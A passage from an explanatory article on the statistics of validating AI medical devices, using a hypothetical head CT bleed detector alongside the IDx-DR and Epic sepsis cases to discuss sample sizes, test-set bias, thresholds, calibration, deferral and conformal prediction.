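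If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. After 300 large bleeds without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 large bleeds with no misses. If a fifth of all bleeds are large, the network handles 200 large ones a year, so collecting 3,000 would take 15 years.

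A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the company would then need about 4,700 cases. A good model can also fail such a test. One that misses 1 large bleed in 2,000 has half the allowed miss rate, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss.

Companies can shorten the wait by searching the archives of many hospitals, since 15 networks of this size would supply 3,000 large bleeds from a single year. For rarer failures, or ones nobody has thought to look for, testing before release won't produce a useful bound on the failure rate. Companies then need a control that blocks the failure outright, or a second safeguard whose failure rate they can measure.

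### Small groups of patients

A group with a tenth of all bleeds contributes about 50 to the sample of 487. If the model detects 46 of them, its measured sensitivity in that group is 92%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points either way. The true value could be as low as 84.5% or as high as 99.5%. This simple formula works poorly in small samples when the rate is close to 100%, and an exact calculation gives a range from 81% to 98%. On either calculation, the model could be well above the 88% criterion for this group or well below it.

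Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 700 bleeds in the group. The FDA does not expect companies to collect that many for every group. Its draft recommends a reasonable number of patients in each group, and a sample large enough for statistical proof only where the company makes a specific claim about a group's results. This is a sensible compromise, provided nobody takes "no significant difference" among 50 patients as evidence that the model works equally well for them.

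A separate claim about patients on blood thinners, who have a fifth of all bleeds, would be much harder to support. Showing a sensitivity above 88% in this group alone would again take 487 bleeds. To find that many, the company would need about 48,700 consecutive scans or a deliberate search for patients on these drugs.

### Test scans that differ from the hospital's

A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct biased selection. Suppose the model detects 98% of obvious bleeds and 74% of faint ones. In the hospital, a quarter of bleeds are faint, so the model's overall sensitivity there is 92%. If only a tenth of the bleeds in the test are faint, the expected result is 95.6%. Testing ten times as many scans selected in the same way would make the 95.6% estimate more precise, but the model's sensitivity in this hospital would still be 92%.

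Drawing test cases from archives makes this kind of error more likely. A search for "bleeding" in old radiology reports finds the bleeds that a radiologist saw and leaves out those that everyone missed. Companies also tend to use a far higher proportion of positive cases than a hospital would see, which is efficient but makes a flag more likely to be correct in testing than in the hospital. In a test set where half the scans show a bleed, about 90% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with only a third in the hospital.

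The FDA generally wants test scans to come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three sites are much better than one, but they are too few to show much about how performance varies between hospitals. If sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of three hospitals has a standard error of at least 4 ÷ √3, or 2.3 points, however many scans each one supplies. Testing at more hospitals would reduce this error.

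Test results can also leave out scans that the software rejects. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app appears more accurate because some of the photographs it rejects are difficult to diagnose rather than poor quality. Suppose the head CT software rejects 30 of the 487 scans with bleeds and detects 430 of the remaining 457. Its sensitivity is 94% if the company leaves out the rejected scans. If the company counts them as misses, sensitivity is 88% and the software fails the test. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis under this worst-case assumption.

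### When the reference diagnosis is uncertain

Testers count the model's errors by comparing its output with a reference diagnosis, usually from a panel of radiologists, who make mistakes too.

Even a small error rate in the panel can distort the results when the condition is rare. In 9,740 consecutive scans, 487 patients have a bleed and 9,253 don't. Suppose the panel wrongly records a bleed in 0.5% of the patients without one, or about 46 people. The model flags perhaps 5 of them, so the other 41 count as missed bleeds. The measured sensitivity falls from 92% to 85%, and the model fails a test it should have passed.

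Errors that the panel shares with the model raise the measured sensitivity instead. If the panel overlooks 20 of the 39 bleeds that the model misses, those 20 patients count as healthy, and the measured sensitivity rises to 96%. These errors are more dangerous because they hide faint bleeds, which are the most important ones to include in a safety test. A later scan or illness can reveal some of them, but not every patient returns to the same hospital.

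The FDA asks companies to describe the uncertainty in the reference diagnosis, how much the clinicians who supplied it disagreed and what happened to unclear cases. Each clinician should judge the scans without seeing the others' answers or the device's output, which could draw them towards the device's mistakes. A company can check whether the disagreements affect its conclusion by recalculating sensitivity twice, first counting every disputed scan as positive and then counting every one as negative. If the device passes both times, the uncertainty about those scans doesn't matter much.

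### Using the same test set again

A 5% chance of wrongly passing applies to one model and one test. Suppose a company develops 20 versions of its model, each with a true sensitivity of 88%, and runs all of them on the same 487 bleeds. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Because the versions are similar and are tested on the same scans, their results would tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance would be lower. It would still be well above 5% unless the versions behaved almost identically. The company could then release the version that passed, with a test report that looks sound to anyone who doesn't know about the other 19.

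Less obvious kinds of reuse have the same effect. A developer may look through the missed bleeds, adjust the training data to prevent similar misses, and run the test again. A developer may also use the test results to choose the operating threshold. In both cases, the test scans have become part of the development data.

To prevent this, the FDA recommends keeping developers away from the test data, fixing the study plan before the test begins, and justifying any repeated test. It also asks for a record of any differences between the tested and released versions. ISO's 2025 draft suggests a blind analysis during data collection, which withholds from developers the information that could affect the outcome.

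A company that plans to test several versions can allow for this in its sample size. For 20 versions, it could allow each one a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing (5% divided by 20). That roughly doubles the number of bleeds needed, to about 1,000. If the company has already used the test results to change the model, it needs new scans.

### Models that score alike but behave differently

Even a fresh, representative test set may not reveal how differently models will perform on other data, because their behaviour is incompletely specified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the model's starting parameters. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their results varied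 more on data that differed from the training data in particular ways. For example, copies of a model for diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training.

They called the cause underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on the test. This differs from overfitting, in which a model learns details of the training data that don't carry over to new cases. According to ISO's 2025 draft, a large gap between the errors on training data and on separate test data can reveal overfitting. Underspecified models may show no such gap, because each does well on both.

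In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that accuracy on ordinary test data often predicted accuracy on new kinds of data very closely. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images. A medical device company therefore can't assume that the model with the best test score will also do best on a new hospital's scans.

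Suppose two copies of the head CT model are tested on the same 1,000 bleeds and each misses 80. They might miss the same 80, or they might miss entirely different ones, so that their results differ for 160 patients. On a new make of scanner, one copy's sensitivity might fall to 90% and the other's to 75%. The company could not have known from the ordinary test which copy to release.

In a stress test, the company collects or creates scans with changes it can foresee, such as a new scanner, thinner slices or more movement, and checks performance on each. The FDA recommends testing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes like these, to an extent that depends on the risk. Comparing several copies of the model is also useful when nobody has reference diagnoses for the new scans. If two copies disagree on 10% of the scans, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate across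 all the new scans is at least 5%. Agreement is less reassuring, because both copies may have learned the same mistake.

### When testing the model also tests the control

ISO's 2025 draft advises that tests of the model can verify controls. This is true for some controls, but only if the test includes the circumstances in which the control should act.

| Control in the head CT software | A test of the control | What testing the model on ordinary head CT scans leaves open |
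|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection of anything but a head CT | Submit scans of other body parts and count how many the software accepts | Everything, since no scan triggers the rejection |
| Training scans from many makes of scanner | Compare models trained with and without the extra scans, on makes absent from both training sets | Whether the extra scans made a difference |
| "Image quality limited" banner | Compare how radiologists read blurred scans with and without it | Whether anyone reads more carefully because of it |
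| A radiologist's reading of every scan | Study radiologists as they use the software | How many of the model's misses they catch |

The rejection feature is the easiest to verify. If a tester submits 3,000 varied scans of chests, knees and abdomens and the software accepts none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate at which it accepts such scans. The tester should also check how many head scans the feature rejects, because rejecting too many creates a new risk.

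The effect of the control built into the training data is harder to isolate. Suppose the company trains one model with the extra scans and one without, and tests both on the same 487 bleeds from unfamiliar scanners. The model with the extra scans detects 20 bleeds that the other misses, and misses 5 that the other detects. That is a net gain of 15 bleeds, or 3.1 percentage points (95% interval about 1.1 to 5.1), so the control works, at least for these two models. A cautious company would repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because two models trained on identical data can also differ.

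Testing both models on the same scans makes the margin of error much smaller. If the company had tested each model on its own set of 487 bleeds, the margin around the 3.1-point difference would have been about 3.7 points either way, and the company couldn't have ruled out that the extra scans did nothing.

Not every control needs a comparison of the model with and without it. If the finished model meets its criterion on scans from unfamiliar scanners, the risk from those scanners may be acceptable regardless of which design choice produced the result. In that case, van Vroonhoven's advice against estimating risk without a built-in control makes sense. The comparison becomes necessary when the company claims that the control reduces risk by a specific amount, or later wants to drop the control to save money.

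### Synthetic scans and altered patient records

Synthetic data, which ISO's 2025 draft also suggests for verifying controls, can include altered scans. For the head CT software, a developer could add a thin layer of artificial blood to scans of healthy patients and vary its thickness, position and brightness. The tester would then know the right answer, which is rarely the case with real scans, and could make a precise comparison between each altered scan and its original, since they differ only in the added blood.

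Testing with synthetic data is a good way to show that a control responds to the condition it is meant for. If the software should warn the radiologist about movement, testers can gradually add artificial blur and see when the warning appears. Synthetic data can also reveal a weakness. If the model misses artificial blood whenever it lies next to the skull, the company has good reason to look for real cases with blood there.

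Turning a good result into a failure rate for patients is much harder. Suppose the model detects all of 3,000 scans with artificial bleeds made by a generator. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate for scans from that generator, but real blood may look different. The 3,000 scans may also be variations on a few dozen originals, in which case they are far from independent. A generator built from the model's training data may leave out the unusual bleeds that the training data lacked.

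A company that has some real cases can compare the model's performance on them with its performance on artificial ones. If the model detects 74% of real faint bleeds but 95% of artificial ones, the artificial bleeds are too easy and results on them shouldn't count towards the sensitivity claim. The FDA accepts that companies may use synthetic data in a submission but asks them to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose.

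The ISO draft suggests changing a patient's recorded race, age or gender and comparing the two diagnoses. This shows only whether the model's output depends on that entry. According to the draft, some conditions depend on demographics, so a changed diagnosis isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same symptoms may need different diagnoses.

An unchanged diagnosis doesn't prove that the model is fair either. The FDA points out that a model can pick up other information that correlates with a patient's demographics. That information stays in the record when the tester changes one field. A model that doesn't use gender at all may also miss more disease in women because their symptoms differ from those of the men in its training data. Testers would find this only by comparing the model's diagnoses with the correct ones in each group. The method is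 even less useful for the head CT software, which receives images, because a tester can't change the patient's age in a brain scan by editing one entry.

A company that alters patient records and counts how many diagnoses change is testing the model. To test a control, it has to do this both with and without the control. If the control is meant to reduce bias, such as removing race from the inputs or rebalancing the training data, fewer diagnoses should change with it in place. The company still needs error rates in real patients to show that the control has reduced harm.

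### The status of the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA issued its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and the agency's page marks it as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on the second-tier list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but on 1 October 2026 it listed completing the guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

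Even the final guidance would contain recommendations, not legal requirements, and companies could propose other methods. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two large trade associations have argued that the draft partly repeats existing guidance.

The draft also tries to clear up confusion over the word "validation". Developers often use it for selecting data or tuning the model, but the FDA uses it to mean confirming that the finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The agency therefore wants companies to avoid the word when they describe training and tuning (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). A reviewer who sees "validated on 5,000 scans" needs to know which meaning the company intends, because scans used for tuning provide no independent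 evidence.

For a validation study, the FDA asks companies to set out in advance:

- the main outcome, and the result that counts as success, with a clinical reason for choosing it;
- the number of cases, with a calculation showing that the study has enough power;
- the statistical methods, including any correction for testing several outcomes;
- the groups for separate analysis, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and make of equipment.

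When software helps clinicians interpret medical images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. This study needs its own sample size because it measures the clinicians as well as the software.

The draft recommends that companies justify their own minimum number of cases and required sensitivity before seeing the results. It sets no values for either, and a single standard would make little sense for products as different as a bleeding detector and a heart monitor. If companies follow the recommendation, reviewers will be able to tell whether a sample of 487 cases was chosen by calculation or was simply what was available.

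### The evidence behind authorised devices

Published reviews suggest that outsiders often can't make that distinction for devices already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of all 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 2023. Of these summaries, 46.7% gave no study design, 53.3% no sample size and 81.6% no number of sites. Only six devices had results from a randomised trial. Among the 305 devices whose summaries stated when the data were collected, 252 used only retrospective data.

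Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, and the middle half of the studies had between 135 and 700. For a head CT detector, 300 consecutive patients would include about 15 with a bleed, so a measured sensitivity of 92% would have a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points. If the company had chosen the scans so that half showed a bleed, the margin would be about 4 points. A reader can't tell which margin is closer without knowing the study design.

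Japan's public documents have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found 20 approved products with tests of the software on its own. None had complete information on patients' age, sex and ethnicity or nationality, and for 16 the documents gave only the number of cases. One product for detecting COVID-19 had a sensitivity of 88.5% in 87 patients with the disease. The margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points either way, and it would generally be wider for smaller groups of those patients.

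These reviews describe what regulators and companies published, and regulators usually see more than the public does. A sample size may have been calculated even if a summary omits it, but the omission prevents hospitals and independent researchers from checking whether the evidence fits their own patients.

Clinical trials are rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked the FDA's device records through 5 December 2025 to a trial registry and a database of medical papers. They found registered trials for 34 devices, 30 of them prospective. In radiology, the figure was 3 out of 1,059. This search misses unregistered studies, and a detector may not need a trial of patient outcomes if strong evidence already links faster detection to better outcomes. Still, the finding means that for nearly all these devices,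 the health benefit of a correct flag is inferred.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024 and found that those without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

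In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) reached a similar result for 903 devices. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test less may also differ in how carefully they design and maintain their products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a device can miss bleeds for years without anyone noticing a pattern.

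AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports a recommendation for prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance, followed by trials of 2,000 or more across several centres. For the head CT software, 500 consecutive patients would include only 25 with a bleed, so a measured sensitivity of 92% would have a margin of error of almost 11 percentage points. With 2,000 patients, the margin would still be more than 5 points. For a device that detects a rare condition, a better rule would set a minimum number of patients who have the condition.

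## Performance thresholds and declining to answer

A manufacturer with enough test scans still has to set two numbers, both called thresholds. One is the minimum performance a device must show before release, such as a sensitivity above 88%. The other is the operating threshold, the model score at which the device flags a scan.

The minimum applies once, to the model as a whole. It keeps weak models off the market, but a model that barely passes can still miss almost 120 bleeds in 1,000. The operating threshold applies to every scan and determines which patients are flagged. Wherever the company sets it, some bleeds will probably score below it and some healthy patients above it.

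Sensitivity and specificity each mean little alone. A company could meet any minimum for sensitivity by lowering the operating threshold far enough. The acceptance criterion therefore needs a minimum for specificity too, and the company has to release the device with the same operating threshold it used in the test.

### Moving the operating threshold

Suppose the company considers a lower operating threshold for the head CT software. The figures are illustrative and cover one year.

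| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Bleeds the model misses | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| Flags per day | 8 | 13 |
| Share of flags with a bleed | 33% | 20% |

The lower threshold flags 1,940 more scans, of which only 40 show a bleed. That adds 1,900 ÷ 40 = 47.5 false alarms for each extra bleed flagged. Lowering the threshold does not improve the model, which still ranks the scans in the same order.

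Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a missed bleed compares with the harm of a false alarm. Suppose that flagging a real bleed prevents an amount of harm B, that flagging a healthy patient causes an amount of harm C, and that p is the probability that a scan shows a bleed. A flag then does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 100 times C, the company should flag any scan with a probability above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If B is only 20 times C, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The 1,940 scans between the two thresholds have an average probability of 2.1%, so the company should lower its threshold if it believes the ratio is 100, but not if it believes the ratio is 20.

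B is easy to overestimate because a flag prevents harm only if the radiologist would otherwise have missed the bleed or read the scan too late. If the radiologists would have found 30 of the 40 extra bleeds promptly without a flag, the lower threshold adds only 10 useful flags a year, with 190 false alarms for each.

### How false alarms cause harm

At five minutes a scan, the 1,900 extra false alarms put about 158 hours of reading a year ahead of other patients' scans. The patients who wait include those whose bleeds the model missed and those with emergencies it can't detect. Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, warn that software that detects only bleeding could move a scan showing a large, dangerous mass towards the end of the queue.

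A false alarm that a doctor believes can do more direct harm. The patient may have another scan, with more radiation, or be transferred to a distant hospital. The doctor may stop a blood thinner that the patient needs. Frequent false alarms may also make radiologists pay less attention to the true ones.

Correct flags don't always bring the expected benefit either. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested an Aidoc tool on nearly 10,000 head CT scans from 2021. Radiologists detected bleeds less accurately with the tool, and their reports on positive scans took longer on average.

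### IDx-DR and limits fixed beforehand

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the device at ten US primary care practices. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes in 2017, none of whom had an earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. Practice staff with four hours' training took the photographs. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images taken by expert photographers.

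The company had locked the system and set its operating threshold before the trial. An outside contractor kept the company from accessing the system or the results until the data were final. For each measure, the study plan set a lower limit that the trial had to rule out and a higher target that the investigators had discussed with the FDA.

| | Limit to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
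|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results beat their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but much weaker evidence that it is above 85%. The 75% limit was not lenient compared with ordinary care, since Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists achieved sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard.

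An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. The investigators attribute the fall partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to a less selective group of patients. If the FDA had relied on the laboratory figure, it would have expected the device to miss 3% of cases instead of about 13%.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker accepts contractual liability for its results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics now use it. The paper also notes that the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to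 100%.

*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that a study in the Netherlands found the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. The same device could therefore meet or miss a minimum sensitivity of 85%, so the acceptance criterion has to specify the grading standard as well as the percentage.

### The Epic sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that calculates a sepsis score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

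Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a score of 6 or more, a threshold Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

The Michigan study also found that the model ranked patients less accurately than Epic had reported, which a different threshold would not fix. The area under the curve, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

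Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had partly learned to predict what clinicians already knew. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

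According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the study's low threshold would produce more false alarms. That is true, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases. When a model ranks patients this poorly, no threshold can give both high sensitivity and few false alarms. Results elsewhere varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 for the same version of the model.

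In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It outperformed the original at every site, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

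Those thresholds differed greatly, although all four health systems had tuned the model locally. Michigan reached 60% sensitivity at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia reached it at 37. Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

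### Calibration

A threshold is easier to carry from one hospital to another if the score has the same meaning in both. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 scans with a score of 0.30 show a bleed. To measure calibration, testers sort scans into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

Σ (scans in group ÷ all scans) × |share with a bleed − average score|

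If half the scans have an average score of 0.02 and 2% of them show a bleed, that half adds nothing to the calibration error. If the other half have an average score of 0.18 but only 8% show a bleed, the overall error is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 percentage points.

Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking unchanged but make the scores too low. A model that gave every patient a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated in the invented hospital network, where 5% of patients have a bleed, but its scores couldn't be used to rank them.

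A model can also lose its calibration without changing. Suppose a clinic with fewer emergencies adopts the head CT software, and only 1% of its patients have a bleed. Even if bleeds and healthy brains look the same as before, a score that meant a 30% chance of bleeding now means 7.6%, because the odds of a bleed at any given score fall in proportion to the odds across all patients. Developers can correct this by fitting a curve that converts scores to probabilities, but they need local scans with reference diagnoses.

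The rule for choosing an operating threshold, p > C ÷ (B + C), requires p to be a well-calibrated probability. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, propose using calibrated probabilities of bleeding to order the reading queue, instead of reading scans in order of arrival.

### Refusing unsuitable inputs

Some inputs are so poor that any output would be a guess. IDx-DR has a separate quality check, which prompts the operator to retake a bad photograph and, after three failures, to widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. In the trial, the device still gave no result for 33 of the 852 people who had a reference diagnosis, and 10 of the 33 had the disease.

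The reported sensitivity leaves out 10 people with the disease for whom the system declined to give a result. The system detected 173 of the other 198 people with the disease, or 87.4% before statistical adjustment. If the 10 refusals count as misses, the figure is 173 of 208, or 83.2%. The lower figure is fairer if patients who get no result go home without a diagnosis, but if the clinic sends them all to an eye specialist, the refusal has worked as a risk control.

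The second Epic model has a similar rule, with larger consequences. On the developer's advice, hospitals discard its scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Counting those cases as misses would lower the sensitivity from 60% to 42% (0.60 × 0.70).

A refusal rule covers only the problems its designers thought of. The head CT software can reject a knee scan or a badly blurred head scan, but a clear scan of an unusual bleed will pass every quality check.

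### Deferring uncertain cases

Besides refusing bad inputs, a device can defer difficult cases to a clinician when the model's score is neither high nor low. The head CT software could use both operating thresholds from the table above and report the 1,940 scans that score between them as uncertain. The radiologist would then get a warning on 40 of the model's 80 misses, but the software would still classify the other 40 as normal.

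Yoon and colleagues tested a real detector of this kind on 1,000 consecutive head CT scans. The detector gives each image slice a probability of bleeding. If three or more slices scored at least 0.9, the scan went into a high-probability group. If no more than one slice scored above 0.6, it went into a low-probability group. The software made no prediction for the remaining scans.

| Group | Scans | Scans with acute bleeding | Share of the group |
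|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 103 | 83 | 81% |
| No prediction | 168 | 41 | 24% |
| Low probability | 729 | 41 | 6% |

Deferral picked out 41 bleeds that the software had not confidently identified, but another 41, most of them small, fell into the low-probability group. Yoon and colleagues conclude that trained readers should still review the low-probability scans promptly, so the software can help decide which scans to read first but can't replace any of the reading.

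Deferral can make the remaining predictions worse. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The strongest basic model, which combined patient records with chest X-rays, had an area under the curve of 0.739 on all cases. When it deferred its most uncertain cases, its area under the curve, averaged over a range of deferral rates, fell to 0.705. The model often gave correct predictions high uncertainty and wrong ones low uncertainty, especially for rare conditions.

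The usual calibration measure did not show this fault. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average under deferral to 0.764 but more than doubled the overall calibration error. A reviewer who compared the two versions on calibration error alone would have chosen the one without the extra weighting, which deferred the wrong patients. Evidence for deferral has to include the error rate among the cases the device does not defer, separately for each important condition.

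The deferral rate can also be unstable. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that small changes in the uncertainty threshold sometimes made it jump suddenly, even to the point where a model deferred every image. A hospital that plans for 10% of its scans to come back as uncertain needs to know how much that share could change.

Clinicians may treat a deferred case differently than they would have without the software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. For conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model was deferring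 recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The researchers had used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real device can do.

### Conformal prediction

The cut-offs for deferral in Yoon's detector came from experience with earlier scans. Conformal prediction replaces such judgement with a calculation that carries a statistical guarantee. It works with any model that produces probabilities, and instead of one answer it gives a set of answers that are plausible at a chosen error rate. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* sets out the procedure for heart disease. For the head CT software, it could run as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

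1. The company collects 999 scans with reference diagnoses that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. For each scan, it calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A bleed to which the model gave a probability of 0.90 scores 0.10, and a bleed to which it gave 0.05 scores 0.95.
3. It chooses an error rate α, here 1%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It takes the score at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990. Suppose this score is 0.80.
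4. For each new scan, the software keeps every answer whose nonconformity score would be 0.80 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

A scan with a 95% probability of bleeding gets the set {bleed}, and one with a 3% probability gets {no bleed}. At 40%, the set contains both answers, and the software leaves the decision to the radiologist.

The guarantee is that the set Γ(X) for a new scan X contains the correct answer Y with a probability of at least 1 − α:

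P(Y ∈ Γ(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the 999 scans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,000 would have been equally likely. If there are no ties, the new scan's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of falling within the first 990. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces more sets with both answers in them.

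Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, adapted the idea to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their method guarantees, with high probability, that a chosen share of the scans in the high-risk group are abnormal and a chosen share in the low-risk group are not. With targets of 90% and 95%, it made no prediction for 14% of scans. It produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single threshold that met the same target for the low-risk group.

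The rule from Yoon's study did less well when the mix of scans changed. In one set, 92% of the scans it called high-risk were abnormal, but in a larger set 70% were. A hospital can recalculate conformal cut-offs whenever it has a new set of representative scans, without retraining the model.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. With an error rate of 1%, the head CT software can omit the correct answer from 200 of 20,000 sets. All 200 could belong to patients with a bleed, in which case the sets would include the correct answer for 99% of patients overall but only 80% of those with a bleed. At an error rate of 5%, software that returned {no bleed} for everyone would meet the guarantee, because 95% of the patients have no bleed.

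Class-wise (Mondrian) conformal prediction deals with this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. Gamble (2024), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, applied it to a bleeding detector using 491 head CT scans and found it useful for identifying challenging cases. The method needs enough calibration scans for every diagnosis. Even a 95% guarantee for bleeds would allow 50 prediction sets a year that wrongly exclude bleeding, which is more than the 40 bleeds the radiologists miss on their own.

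The same averaging can hide failures in groups of patients. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts for Alzheimer's disease. Coverage was right overall, but too high for patients who were easy to predict and too low for high-risk groups, including carriers of a gene variant linked to the disease. Adjustments aimed at those groups restored their coverage. However, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that methods that adapt to local groups often produced much larger prediction sets, and that their results varied more between runs.

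No version of the method can guarantee 99% coverage for an individual patient. For a patient with a rare kind of bleed, the prediction set might almost always be wrong. Even the average coverage depends on which scans happened to be in the calibration set. With 999 calibration scans, the long-run coverage would usually lie between 98.3% and 99.5%.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in practice, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients can break it. Several recent tests moved a model to new data and compared the coverage with the target:

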